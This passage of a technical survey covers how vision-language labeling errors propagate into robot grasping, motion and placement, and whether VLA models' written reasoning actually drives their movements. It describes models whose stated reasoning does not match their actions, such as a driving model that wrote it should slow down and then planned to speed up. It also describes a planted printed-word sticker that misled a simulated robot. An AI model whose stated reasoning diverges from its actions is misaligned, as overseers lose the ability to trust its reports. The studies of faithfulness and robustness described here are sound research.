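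Robots can also check the scene again. In *SPARK* (2026), a program flags doubtful parts of the map, the robot revisits them, and the new observations replace old entries. This improved the robot's answers to questions about its surroundings on every map tested, and the corrected maps held 13% to 41% fewer objects than maps that added the new observations without replacing old entries. *OpenBelief-Nav* has the robot check its target on arrival. If the check fails, the robot excludes that object for the current request but leaves the map unchanged, so a later request could presumably send it to the same wrong place.

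### Printed words in a simulated home

*Not What You Asked For* (May 2026) measures how often a wrong label leads a simulated robot to grasp the wrong object. The robot had to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and take it to a particular piece of furniture. When the researchers added a printed sticker with the object's name, the robot picked up a different object in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%).

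In 37 of the 40 runs, the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, the sticker was partly behind a knife, and its word was visible in the picture the robot used to identify the knife. The robot picked up the knife instead. It then put the wrong object down at the destination in 7 of the 40 runs. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object there but failed to put it down, as it had with the right object when there was no sticker.

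The robot used CLIP to score each object's image against the request, and when a score passed a threshold, it wrote the requested name into its map at that spot. The wrong label stayed in the map after the word left the robot's view. In several runs, the robot explored elsewhere for some seconds before coming back to pick the sticker up. In all 40 runs, it acted on the stored coordinates without running recognition again, although the sticker was back in view. A second check with the same classifier might not have helped much, since the word would still have been there.

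Adjusting the threshold would not have solved the problem. Without a sticker, a threshold could separate the requested objects, which scored between 0.28 and 0.30, from other objects, which scored between 0.17 and 0.25. But the printed name scored in the same range as the object it named, so a threshold high enough to reject the word would also reject the object.

There are good reasons not to apply the 67.8% to real robots:

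- The original robot software uses a detector that printed words do not mislead. The researchers gave CLIP the final say over labels so that the weakness could show. They argue that many robots do recognise objects with CLIP-like models, and they first confirmed the weakness in a separate agent, which can only navigate.
- Only 59 of the 1,199 available tasks qualified. Without a sticker, the robot completed 10 tasks and failed only at the last step in another 49. The researchers excluded the rest because they could not have attributed a failure there to the word. They call 67.8% an exact figure for this pool, which is fair, but as an estimate for other homes 59 runs would leave a range of roughly 55% to 78%.
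- The simulator simplifies grasping. An object counts as picked up when the gripper is close enough, with no contact forces, so the study doesn't show whether a real gripper could have lifted a sticker off a table.

The researchers also made the sticker easy to see and planted the error on purpose, so their result shows what happens after a wrong label but not how often one arises by accident.

### Grip force from a name

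To lift an object, a gripper has to press hard enough for friction to hold the weight. In the simplest model, the smallest sufficient force is

$$F_{\min} = \frac{mg}{\mu},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between fingers and object. A camera measures neither $m$ nor $\mu$. Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, had GPT-4 guess both from a short description. For "empty paper cup" it guessed 10 grams and 0.4, which gives 0.25 newtons. For "paper cup filled with water" it guessed 250 grams and 0.6, or 4.08 newtons.

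The approach's mass guesses were 2.5 times too high on average, but it still worked fairly well. In ten trials on each of 12 delicate or soft objects, the robot lifted the object without slipping or damage 80% of the time, compared with 28% for a gripper that always closed with full force.

Now suppose a recognition model mistakes the material and labels the empty paper cup "glass tumbler". A language model might guess 250 grams and a friction of 0.4 for a tumbler (these two numbers are made up), and the force becomes

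$$F = \frac{0.25 \times 9.8}{0.4} \approx 6.1 \text{ newtons}.$$

The real cup weighed 3.6 grams and needed about 0.11 newtons, so the gripper presses with more than 50 times the necessary force. In Xie and colleagues' comparison tests, a gripper that closed until it measured 2 newtons failed with the empty cup in five of ten trials, and one that closed to 10 newtons failed every time. This cup would therefore very likely crumple. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because a glass tumbler labelled as a paper cup is gripped with 0.25 newtons, slips through the fingers and stays on the counter.

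The controller closes the fingers until the measured force reaches the guessed target, without testing whether that target is right. It also measures how springy the object is as it closes, but the target force doesn't change in response. GPT-4's guesses of springiness were off by a factor of 6.5.

The guesses also tend to follow the typical object, even when the description departs from it. With the original prompt, the model guessed 200 grams for a large avocado that weighed 306 grams, the same as for an ordinary one, and the robot lifted it in two of ten trials. The model guessed 20 grams for a wet sponge that weighed 92 grams, and every attempt failed. The model's prior about sponges directly affected the robot's grip, when the word "wet" should have mattered more. Xie and colleagues also trained a model further on comparisons between objects. When the prompt also asked that model to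 compare the object with lighter and heavier ones, the robot succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials on these and two other unusual objects.

Newer models still tend to press too hard, even when they recognise the object. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a picture of each object and used the force it proposed. Over 150 grasps of 30 objects, the force was excessive (more than three times the minimum, or 4 newtons above it) in 34% and too weak in 3%. The models they tested usually recognised the object but then assumed that it was rigid and had a textbook friction value, although this gripper's soft fingers hold most things much better than that. A champagne glass needed 1 newton, but the proposals ranged from 3.6 to 7.0 because the model judged the glass slippery.

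Shang and colleagues then showed the model seven similar objects and the force each had needed. Excessive force dropped to 1.3% of grasps, while insufficient force rose to 11.3%. This was an improvement overall because a program that tightens the grip when it detects slipping rescued every weak grasp, whereas no similar correction can restore a crushed box.

### When touch can overrule the name

A robot with sensitive fingertips can use an object's name as a starting point. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, measured 270 fruits and vegetables of 52 kinds. Their robot recognises the kind, then draws 512 candidate combinations of stiffness, mass and friction from the measurements for that kind. As the fingers close and lift, the software gives more weight to the candidates that fit the sensor readings, and it updates the grip force 250 times a second.

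The table shows their results on simulated grasps.

| How the robot set the force | Objects held | Average force error |
|---|---|---|
| Average values for the kind, no touch | 89% | 0.70 N |
| Right kind, corrected by touch | 95% | 0.51 N |
| Wrong kind, corrected by touch | 93% | 0.62 N |
| No kind given, corrected by touch | 94% | 0.61 N |

For the third row, Beveridge and Nayar deliberately gave the robot the wrong kind, for example apple values for an apricot. With touch, the wrong name hurt performance only a little, and the robot did about as well as with no name. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the differences among the last three rows may be chance. The correction did seem to take longer, since the total excess force over the grasp was about twice as large with the wrong kind as with the right one.

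The robot draws its candidates once and only reweights them afterwards, so if none resembles the object, it has to use the nearest one. An apple and an apricot are fairly similar, and a glass ornament labelled as a pear would be a harder test. Even with real produce, the method did worse on items far from the average for their kind.

A label can also affect how a planner simulates an object, as well as the force the robot uses. In *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a VLM names the objects, guesses physical properties such as mass and friction, and picks one of three physics simulators, depending on whether an object is rigid, stiff but bendable, or soft. The system tests the robot's movements in that simulation, and the VLM revises them until they succeed. Success rates on seven real tasks ranged from 40% to 90%, while the three comparison systems never exceeded 20%. Liu and colleagues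 acknowledge that wrong guesses about physical properties can affect the plan. The simulation can't expose a wrong material, such as a sponge mistaken for a brick, because the simulated object behaves like the material that the VLM chose.

### Carrying and putting down

Most robots carry a cup of water and a dry sponge along the same path. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the path depend on how objects are labeled. The robot builds a map of the scene and uses CLIP to name each object from a fixed list of categories. A language model takes these names and what the robot is holding, and returns rules for the motion. For example, a cup of water must stay out of the space above a laptop, move carefully near it and not tilt, but a dry sponge may pass over the laptop.

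The software turns "above the laptop" into a region in space by copying the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth surface around them. A function $h(x)$ is negative when the gripper's position $x$ is inside the region and positive outside. A filter alters any command that would take $h$ below zero, so a gripper that starts outside the region stays outside.

That guarantee covers only the regions that the labels produce. If the robot labels the cup of water as a sponge, the software creates no region. The arm still won't bump into the laptop, because the collision rules depend only on shapes, but it may carry a full cup over the keyboard at any angle. The opposite error, labeling a sponge as a cup of water, only causes a harmless detour.

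When the robot puts an object down, the label determines where the object goes, and the shape of the shelf determines where it fits. A drink mislabeled as cleaning fluid fits in the cupboard under the sink as well as the cleaner would. If the robot then records that the cleaning fluid is in the cupboard, its map is wrong, and the real cleaner is still on the counter, where the robot may well go the next time someone asks for a drink.

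### Telling recognition errors from action errors

Researchers usually separate labeling errors from grasping errors by sorting failures after the fact, and these counts attribute more failures to grasping. Of 55 failures in 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced 31 to grasping, 13 to reconstructing the scene, 6 to the VLM's detection and 5 to the planner. *UniManip* (2026) reports grasp failures at 16% and errors in matching words to objects at 5%. In *CLARO* (2026), failed grasps and pushes dominated the 51 failure events recorded on a real robot working in clutter.

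These counts depend on which objects were in the test. A robot has little chance to confuse objects when few of them look alike. Someone classifying failures may also record a crushed cup as a grasping error even when the robot used the wrong force because the cup was mislabeled.

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tests navigation past obstacles such as barriers and branches, and involves no grasping. For each simulated route, it records separately whether a model named the type of obstacle correctly and whether the movements it proposed reached the goal without a collision. The first four columns show the percentage of runs with each combination of these outcomes. The last two, calculated from the first four, show how often the movement succeeded when the name was right and when it was wrong.

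| Model | Right name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, success | Wrong name, failure | Success if name right | Success if name wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.9 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 64 | 61 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 26.5 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 68 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.3 | 12.8 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 57 | 57 |
| Idefics3 8B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 34.2 | 59 | 54 |
| Molmo2 8B | 4.8 | 9.7 | 24.1 | 61.4 | 33 | 28 |
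| Llama-3.2 11B | 4.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 58.7 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4.8 | 23.3 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 17 | 12 |

In 40.4% of runs, Idefics3 misnamed the obstacle but still got past it. Success was at most 7 percentage points more likely when a model named the obstacle correctly, and for Llama-3.2 it was slightly less likely. A robot has to go round a barrier whatever the barrier is called, so a wrong name need not matter. The models also named obstacles and chose movements in separate tasks, so the movement did not have to depend on the name. When a robot fetches objects, the name determines the target, so most runs that combined a wrong name with a smooth delivery would deliver the wrong object.

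Hu and colleagues warn that the four groups don't show what caused an outcome. For example, a model can name a barrier correctly but misjudge its position and hit it. That recognition error would be counted in the "right name, failure" group.

Changing the label and rerunning the rest of the system gives better evidence. Beveridge and Nayar did this by supplying the wrong fruit label. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* instead supplied a perfect map, which raised accuracy on questions about the scene by 12 points, to 83.4%. A similar test on a fetching robot would correct the labels by hand and count the remaining failures.

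None of the studies described so far follows one association from the text in which a language model learned it to the motion of a physical robot. Tong and colleagues controlled the training text but measured only answers. The printed-word study followed an error through to a grasp, but the error was planted and the robot was simulated. *DeliGrasp* used a real arm but did not control what GPT-4 had learned about cups. In one experiment, researchers could train copies of a planner on texts that link blue liquids with drinks to different degrees, put the two bottles in front of a real arm, and count how often it picks up each one.

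### How stage errors combine

A task succeeds only if every stage does, so the success rates multiply. *BINDER* (2025) reports 120 trials with a mobile robot, which reached the target in 114, grasped it in 102 of those and placed it correctly in 94:

$$\frac{114}{120} \times \frac{102}{114} \times \frac{94}{102} = 0.95 \times 0.895 \times 0.922 \approx 0.78.$$

Only a few of the 26 failures involved finding or recognising the object. In 3, the robot did not detect it, and in 2, the robot went to the wrong place or found the object missing.

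A wrong label affects this product differently from a dropped bottle, because the later stages can all still succeed. Let $q$ be the chance that the robot has labelled the right object and $s$ the chance that the physical stages succeed, and assume the two are independent. The robot delivers the right object with probability $qs$, the wrong one with probability $(1-q)s$, and nothing with probability $1-s$. The table uses a made-up $q$ of 95%, first with *BINDER*'s 78% for $s$ and then with the $s$ of a much better arm.

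| Outcome | Physical stages succeed 78% of the time | Physical stages succeed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right object delivered | 74% | 94% |
| Wrong object delivered | 4% | 5% |
| Nothing delivered | 22% | 1% |

With the better arm, total failures fall from about 26% to 6%, but wrong deliveries become slightly more common, and their share of all failures rises from 15% to 83%. Failure counts from robots that often drop things therefore understate how much label errors would matter on a better robot. The robot in the printed-word study is an extreme case. Without any sticker, it found the requested object in only 28% of the 1,199 tasks and completed fewer than 1%, so a wrong label had few chances to cause a wrong delivery.

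The assumption of independence is convenient and probably a little wrong. A shiny, half-hidden bottle is harder to name and also harder to grip.

The map concentrates the errors in fewer homes. Suppose twenty homes each have a robot that fetches the cleaning fluid ten times, and a robot has a 5% chance of error each time it labels the bottle. If each robot labels the bottle afresh for every request, about ten deliveries will be wrong, spread over roughly eight homes. If each robot labels the bottle once and then relies on its map, the average is still ten, but typically one home gets all of them. A hundred test requests in one kitchen would then test only one label.

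## Whether the robot's movement follows the written plan

Suppose a planner answers a request for the cleaning fluid with "pick up the sports drink". A robot with fixed skills will reach for the drink, because its executor chooses the object from the planned step alone. A learned executor that also receives the camera images and the instruction can depart from the plan, taking the right bottle when the plan is wrong or the wrong bottle when the plan is right.

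*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a full planning system using a scripted controller as the executor. The controller got object positions directly from the simulator and carried out nearly everything in the plan, and the system completed about 95% of a set of long tasks. Learned executors follow plans less closely, and how closely varies by model.

### How a plan reaches the arm

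*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes Hi Robot, in which a separate VLM planner sends short text instructions to a learned policy. Other systems use one network for both planning and movement. The VLA π0.5, for example, generates a step such as "pick up the plate" and then the movements for it. It updates the text less often than the movements.

The VLA in *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes a short paragraph before each set of movements. The paragraph lists the objects and their positions and ends with the next step of the task, such as "Turn the knob on the stove." The model then adds 70 empty slots, seven for each of ten time steps (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper). The network fills all the slots in a single pass, and each slot can use information from the images, the instruction, the paragraph and the other slots. The robot carries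 out the ten steps and takes new pictures, and the model writes a new paragraph.

With $V$ for the images, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the written reasoning and $A$ for the action, the model works like this:

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(R \mid V, L)\, P(A \mid V, L, R).$$

The last factor contains $V$ and $L$ as well as $R$. Since the network generated $R$ from $V$ and $L$, the text adds nothing about the scene that the action slots couldn't get directly from $V$ and $L$. The text can still help by working out part of the task in advance, such as turning "put the cleaning fluid away" into "grasp the left bottle", but the formula doesn't require the network to use it.

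### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes whether written reasoning is functional, meaning it improves the robot's performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that selects the action. Suppose a model writes that the left bottle's label reads "glass cleaner" and then takes that bottle. If the model chose the bottle because it was by the sink, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if training the model to write such reasoning improved the robot's performance.

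In DeepThinkVLA, for example, the text helps mostly during training. Yin and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for versions trained only on demonstrations.

| Written reasoning in training | Written reasoning at run time | All four suites | LIBERO-Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 92.7 | 89.6 |
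| Yes | None | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Yes | Random text | 85.1 | 60.2 |
| Yes | The model's own text | 96.8 | 96.8 |

Training with the text added 3.8 points even when the robot wrote nothing at run time, and having it write the text at run time added only another 0.3. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise concludes that such reasoning helps most as a training signal. Random text hurt performance a lot, though, so the network doesn't just ignore whatever is in that position.

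Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to tie the text to the action, with a reward that depended almost entirely on completing the task. In a test that changed the simulated arm's joint limits, success dropped by 32.0 points before this training and 24.4 points after it. Without the text, the trained model's success dropped by 27.7 points, so the text reduced the drop by about 3 points in that test.

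Foutter and colleagues set a stricter standard for faithfulness, using models that drive cars. Their models write a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, such as "keep lane", and then plan a path $a$ from the camera images $o$. In a fully faithful model, each part would depend only on the part before it:

$$P(a, z \mid o) = P(z_1 \mid o)\,P(z_2 \mid z_1)\,P(z_3 \mid z_2)\,P(a \mid z_3).$$

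If the path depended only on the written plan, the images could affect it only through the text, and changing "keep lane" to "turn right" would have to produce a right turn. In DeepThinkVLA's formula, the images and the instruction can also affect the robot's movement directly.

To see whether better driving comes with better reasoning, an annotator used 200 samples to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model often predicted the path more accurately even when its written reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its written reasoning had improved, so driving and reasoning were loosely connected at best.

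The researchers then trained a small VLM as a critic to check whether the parts of a driving model's answer fit together, for instance whether the justification supports the manoeuvre and the path carries it out. They rewarded a driving model for passing these checks as well as for accuracy. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of this model's answers were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accuracy. Its average path error was about 4% larger than the accuracy-only model's. Google's Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and also judged the final answers, which probably makes the critic look a little better than it is.

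Passing the checks doesn't prove that the written plan is faithful, because a model can choose its path some other way and still write text that matches it, as Foutter and colleagues point out.

They also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 driving scenes. The critic-trained model changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them and its text in 18.2%, but the two changed together, for the same reason, in only 7.6% (five scenes). For the accuracy-only model, this figure was 4.5% (three scenes). These counts are too small to show that the critic training helped. In one scene, the accuracy-only model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

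### Changing the object's name

The overwriting test is practical on DeepThinkVLA because its reasoning is plain text. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace each object name in a text with another from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They changed the names in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, and ran each of four conditions for 600 episodes on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. In every condition, success meant completing the original task.

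| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success | Points below the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% | – |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% | 20.8 |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% | 38.0 |

For the last row, the model wrote its reasoning from the correct instruction and the current image, and the researchers inserted that text beneath the wrong instruction. Information about the original task could therefore reach the arm only through the reasoning. Success was 47.8 points higher than in the third row and rose on all ten tasks, so the reasoning must have influenced the movement.

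Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would leave the robot 5 to 15 points below the clean runs, but the gap was 38.0 points. The recovery varied widely by task. Correct reasoning raised success from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0 to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. Some of the remaining gap may come from the wrong instruction itself and some from its conflict with the correct reasoning. The inserted text also had duplicate markers around it, and the researchers did not measure whether these affected success.

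When the instruction was correct but the reasoning contained wrong names, the robot still did what the instruction asked about three times out of four. This may understate the effect of wrong names, because most names on the list belong to objects that were not in the scene. The researchers looked closely at five of these episodes, all of the stove task. In three, the reasoning named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, it named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese. In one of those, the reasoning read, in part, "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Five episodes can only suggest a pattern, but a wrong name may be more likely to misdirect the robot when the named object is present, as when two bottles are on the same counter.

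### Why the effect is largest in one suite

An earlier run of the same name swap, on all four LIBERO suites, gave very different losses.

| Suite | What its ten tasks look like | Points lost with wrong names in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene with the same objects, ten different goals | 19.3 |
| Spatial | One scene with two identical bowls, always one bowl onto a plate | 6.2 |
| Long | Nine scenes, so the scene nearly gives the task away | 4.7 |
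| Object | Ten scenes with one task each, always something into a basket | 3.2 |

In the Goal suite, the picture fits all ten tasks equally well, so the model needs the text to determine whether the robot should open the drawer or move the wine bottle. In the Object suite, the instruction names the item for the basket, but each scene goes with a single task, so the model can work out the item without using any text. Some policies ignore the instruction in this way. A kitchen counter with both bottles on it resembles the Goal suite.

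### A test of the same model with little effect

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and found almost no change in success. They tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered textures, lighting and surrounding objects. Across 100 episodes, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 87% with wrong object identities, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points.

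In a larger run of 1,509 episodes, the researchers used another model to steer DeepThinkVLA towards accurate statements as it generated text. On a separate set of test texts, this raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 episodes, improving in 68 and worsening in 77, so the new text did affect the movements but did not help overall.

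They also compared the text with the fingers' movement. When the text included an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in 76.1%. The "barely moved" cases are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they seem, because each text covers only ten time steps, and a robot can sensibly write about a grasp while its arm is still on the way. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) makes the related point that one step of text can span many bursts of movement and have little to do with the one needed now. Timing explains the release results less well, because the fingers closed in 23.7% of those cases and opened in only 8.7%.

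The two sets of results are partly compatible. The steering mostly corrected statements about the grip and the next action, while Trinh and colleagues changed object names, and the movement may depend more on names than on verbs. In three of the four suites, the text also has little influence on the movement. Still, wrong object identities made no measurable difference in Karnik and colleagues' test, and gibberish did no harm. Random text, however, lowered the score of Yin and colleagues' earlier version by 36.6 points on the Goal suite. Running both kinds of edit on the Goal tasks alone, with the same version of the model, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks.

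Other models depend on their text to different degrees. Karnik and colleagues steered the text of Alpamayo 1.5 in the same way. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, and the car braked more as its text mentioned braking more often. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that gave GraspVLA, a robot model, an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task.

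### A correct plan and a wrong movement

The written plan can also be correct while the arm does something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. The paper's VLA, based on π0, writes a step such as "pick up the soup" and then moves until it writes the next one. On familiar tasks, one version of the model wrote the correct plan every time, and most of its failures came from the movement.

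*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a similar failure between a separate planner and its executor. Each time the planner sent "grasp the screw", the executor failed to recognise the screw and grasped some other object. The planner could tell the robot to drop that object, but repeating the same command did not fix the problem. The paper suggests that a command such as "move up and left" would probably have worked, because the executor could follow it without recognising the screw.

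Wu and colleagues' remedy is to match the plan with its predicted outcome before the robot moves:

1. After the model writes a step, it generates ten different movement sequences for that step.
2. A separate copy of the simulator plays out each sequence.
3. GPT-4o receives the written step, a picture from the start of the task and pictures of the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the step.
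4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The table shows success rates in percent, with 50 trials per task, for models trained on the largest of three datasets.

| Test | π0 without text | π0 with written steps | Written steps plus matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
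| New background and camera position | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |

Written steps helped with reworded instructions, but Wu and colleagues report that spurious correlations between words and objects still caused wrong movements on these instructions. Matching filtered out many of these movements, but it can only choose among those the model proposes. Two of the thirteen new combinations involved putting milk and something else in the basket. Matching raised success only from 2% to 4% on one and from 0% to 4% on the other, probably because the model proposed hardly any sequences that picked up the milk.

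These gains depend on predicting the result of each movement almost perfectly. The same simulator made the predictions and ran the test, so the robot in effect had up to ten attempts at each step and kept one that worked. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the room, and errors in either would let some bad movements through. GPT-4o also misjudged some grasps, especially when something hid the object, and took 7 to 10 seconds per answer, although the checks ran while the system generated movements.

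Matching compares the robot's movement with the plan, not the request. If the person wanted the cleaner but the plan names the sports drink, a movement that picks up the drink still passes.

### Waypoints that the executor ignored

Sending positions instead of words does not ensure that the robot follows the plan. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie and colleagues erased the target position from each waypoint, so that the plan had the arm end each segment where it began. The executor still received the images, the instruction and the planned number of movements. Success on the LIBERO-Long suite stayed at 91.0%.

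The executor starts its calculation from random noise, so its movement varies slightly from run to run. Erasing the target from the plan changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed it 281% as much as new noise, and swapping the instruction 158% as much. So the arm was responding to the camera images and the instruction, and barely using the planned positions.

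The cause resembles the tablecloth shortcut. In the demonstrations, each combination of picture and instruction usually had only one target position, so an executor could match the recorded movements without using the target.

Simply forcing the target into every layer of the executor raised its response to the target to 348% of the noise level, but its success rate fell to 15%. The distance to the target is almost exactly the sum of the small movements that the executor has to produce, so in training it could predict those movements from the target without relying on the pictures. Strong dependence on a plan therefore does not guarantee good control.

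The working version adds noise to the target during training and sometimes removes it. It also uses the extra route into every layer only during the early, coarse steps of turning random noise into a movement. Success rose to 96.2%. Erasing the targets lowered it by 7.4 points, but the robot still completed nearly 89% of the tasks without them. On a real two-armed robot, the new version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the old one in 46, a difference that could be chance. The erasure test took place only in simulation. Erasing a target is also milder than moving it to another object, so these results don't show whether the executor would follow a waypoint to the wrong bottle.

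### What a reader can infer from the text

Written reasoning can help a person predict a robot's movement even if the reasoning doesn't cause the movement. In a VLA, the same network produces the text and the movement from the same picture, so one mistake can show up in both. If the network mistakes the drink for the cleaner, the text may call the drink cleaning fluid while the arm moves toward it. A person who notices the error in the text has good reason to stop the robot. Correcting the text and letting the robot continue is riskier, because the arm may go to the drink anyway.

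Text that agrees with the request is weaker evidence of how the robot will move. It suggests that the model has understood the request, but the arm may still go to another object, as with the soup and the cream cheese. Statements about the gripper are even less reliable, at least in DeepThinkVLA.

To test how closely a robot's movement follows its written reasoning, a builder can put a bottle of cleaning fluid and a bottle of sports drink on the counter, ask for the cleaning fluid, and change only the object's name in the reasoning to "sports drink". If the arm usually reaches for the drink, the reasoning largely controls the choice, and a person can correct the robot by editing the text. If the arm still reaches for the cleaning fluid, a person has to change the instruction or stop the arm instead.

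## Shortcuts learned from robot demonstrations

If the plan names the cleaning fluid but the arm reaches for the drink, the error may lie in the policy that moves the arm rather than in the language model. A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to move from demonstrations, which have regularities that don't appear in text. The camera usually stays in one place, each object sits in one of a few spots, and the person steering the arm seldom drops anything. A policy can learn any of these as a shortcut, as did the policy that identified its task by the cloth on the counter. Tests that keep the pairings from training won't reveal the shortcut.

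### Old scenes and new requests

Deleting the instruction is a quick way to find out whether a robot uses it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) reports this test on three VLAs that their developers had already trained on the LIBERO tasks. Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the tasks. It did badly only in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. It scored 10.2% there, about what a policy would get by doing the same task every time.

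The researchers then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps the LIBERO scenes but changes the request in 50 ways. Some requests name an object that had only been in the background, and others name one that was absent from the LIBERO training. For each trial, they recorded whether the gripper touched the newly requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. The table gives percentages. The two right-hand columns can add up to more than 100 because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial.

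| Model | Original tasks, with instruction | Original tasks, no instruction | New request: touched the named object | New request: touched the old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 65.6 |

With a new request, π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9% of trials and the new one in 13.2%.

A low score on a new request could also mean that the robot can't handle the new object. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old object from the scene in one of the suites and repeated the requests. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. So the robots could do a good part of what they had failed to do, and the old object had been drawing them away. Some of the gain may come from having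 one fewer object on the table. Removing an unrelated object instead would have measured that effect.

The team also trained π0.5 on a real arm, using 20 recordings of one task in each scene and one recording of each of two others. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, most recordings showed the arm picking up the middle one. When asked for the left cup, the model went to the middle one in 8 of 10 trials, and when asked for the right cup, it did so in 7 of 10. It did much better with three soft drinks in identical containers, taking the Coke only once in 20 requests for Sprite or Fanta. But it chose the wrong drink more often when it had to move a cup and then pour a drink into it. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana too, because the arm had always moved the banana next in the recordings.

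### Turning up the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works while the robot is running. The system predicts the next movement twice, with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($a_{\text{uncond}}$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the gripper would move 4 cm towards the drink without an instruction, and 1 cm towards it with the instruction "put the cleaning fluid away". The instruction shifts the movement by 3 cm, which is too little to change the target. With $\omega = 1$, the formula gives the same 1 cm movement towards the drink. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0 and π0.5, the shift becomes 4.5 cm, and the gripper moves half a centimetre towards the cleaner.

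The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA with the text left out, or from a second policy trained without language. For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, the same-model version raised the share of trials that reached the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and task success from 13.2% to 16.8%. The second-policy version raised them to 46.3% and 21.7%. Each prediction took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80. On the real arm, the second-policy version improved success by an average of 17.2 percentage points, but the robot still went to the middle cup in 12 of the 20 trials where the instruction named another cup.

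The method amplifies the instruction's effect on a policy, so it helps little when that effect is weak. OpenVLA-OFT barely responds to its instruction, and even with $\omega = 3$ it completed just 2.1% of the new tasks. Larger values of $\omega$ also make the arm clumsier. Training one policy with the instruction randomly left out, an alternative approach, made performance worse. In one suite, it reduced the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the named object from 39.3% to 9.5%. This is probably because each demonstration without an instruction trains the policy to guess the task from the scene.

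*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) uses a similar contrast, but hides the target object in the camera image and favours movements that become less likely when the object is hidden. Compared with π0 alone, it raised success by 8.9% in simulation and 108% on a real robot. A person or an object detector has to mark the target first, so a detector that marks the drink would make the robot more likely to fetch it.

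### A remembered place

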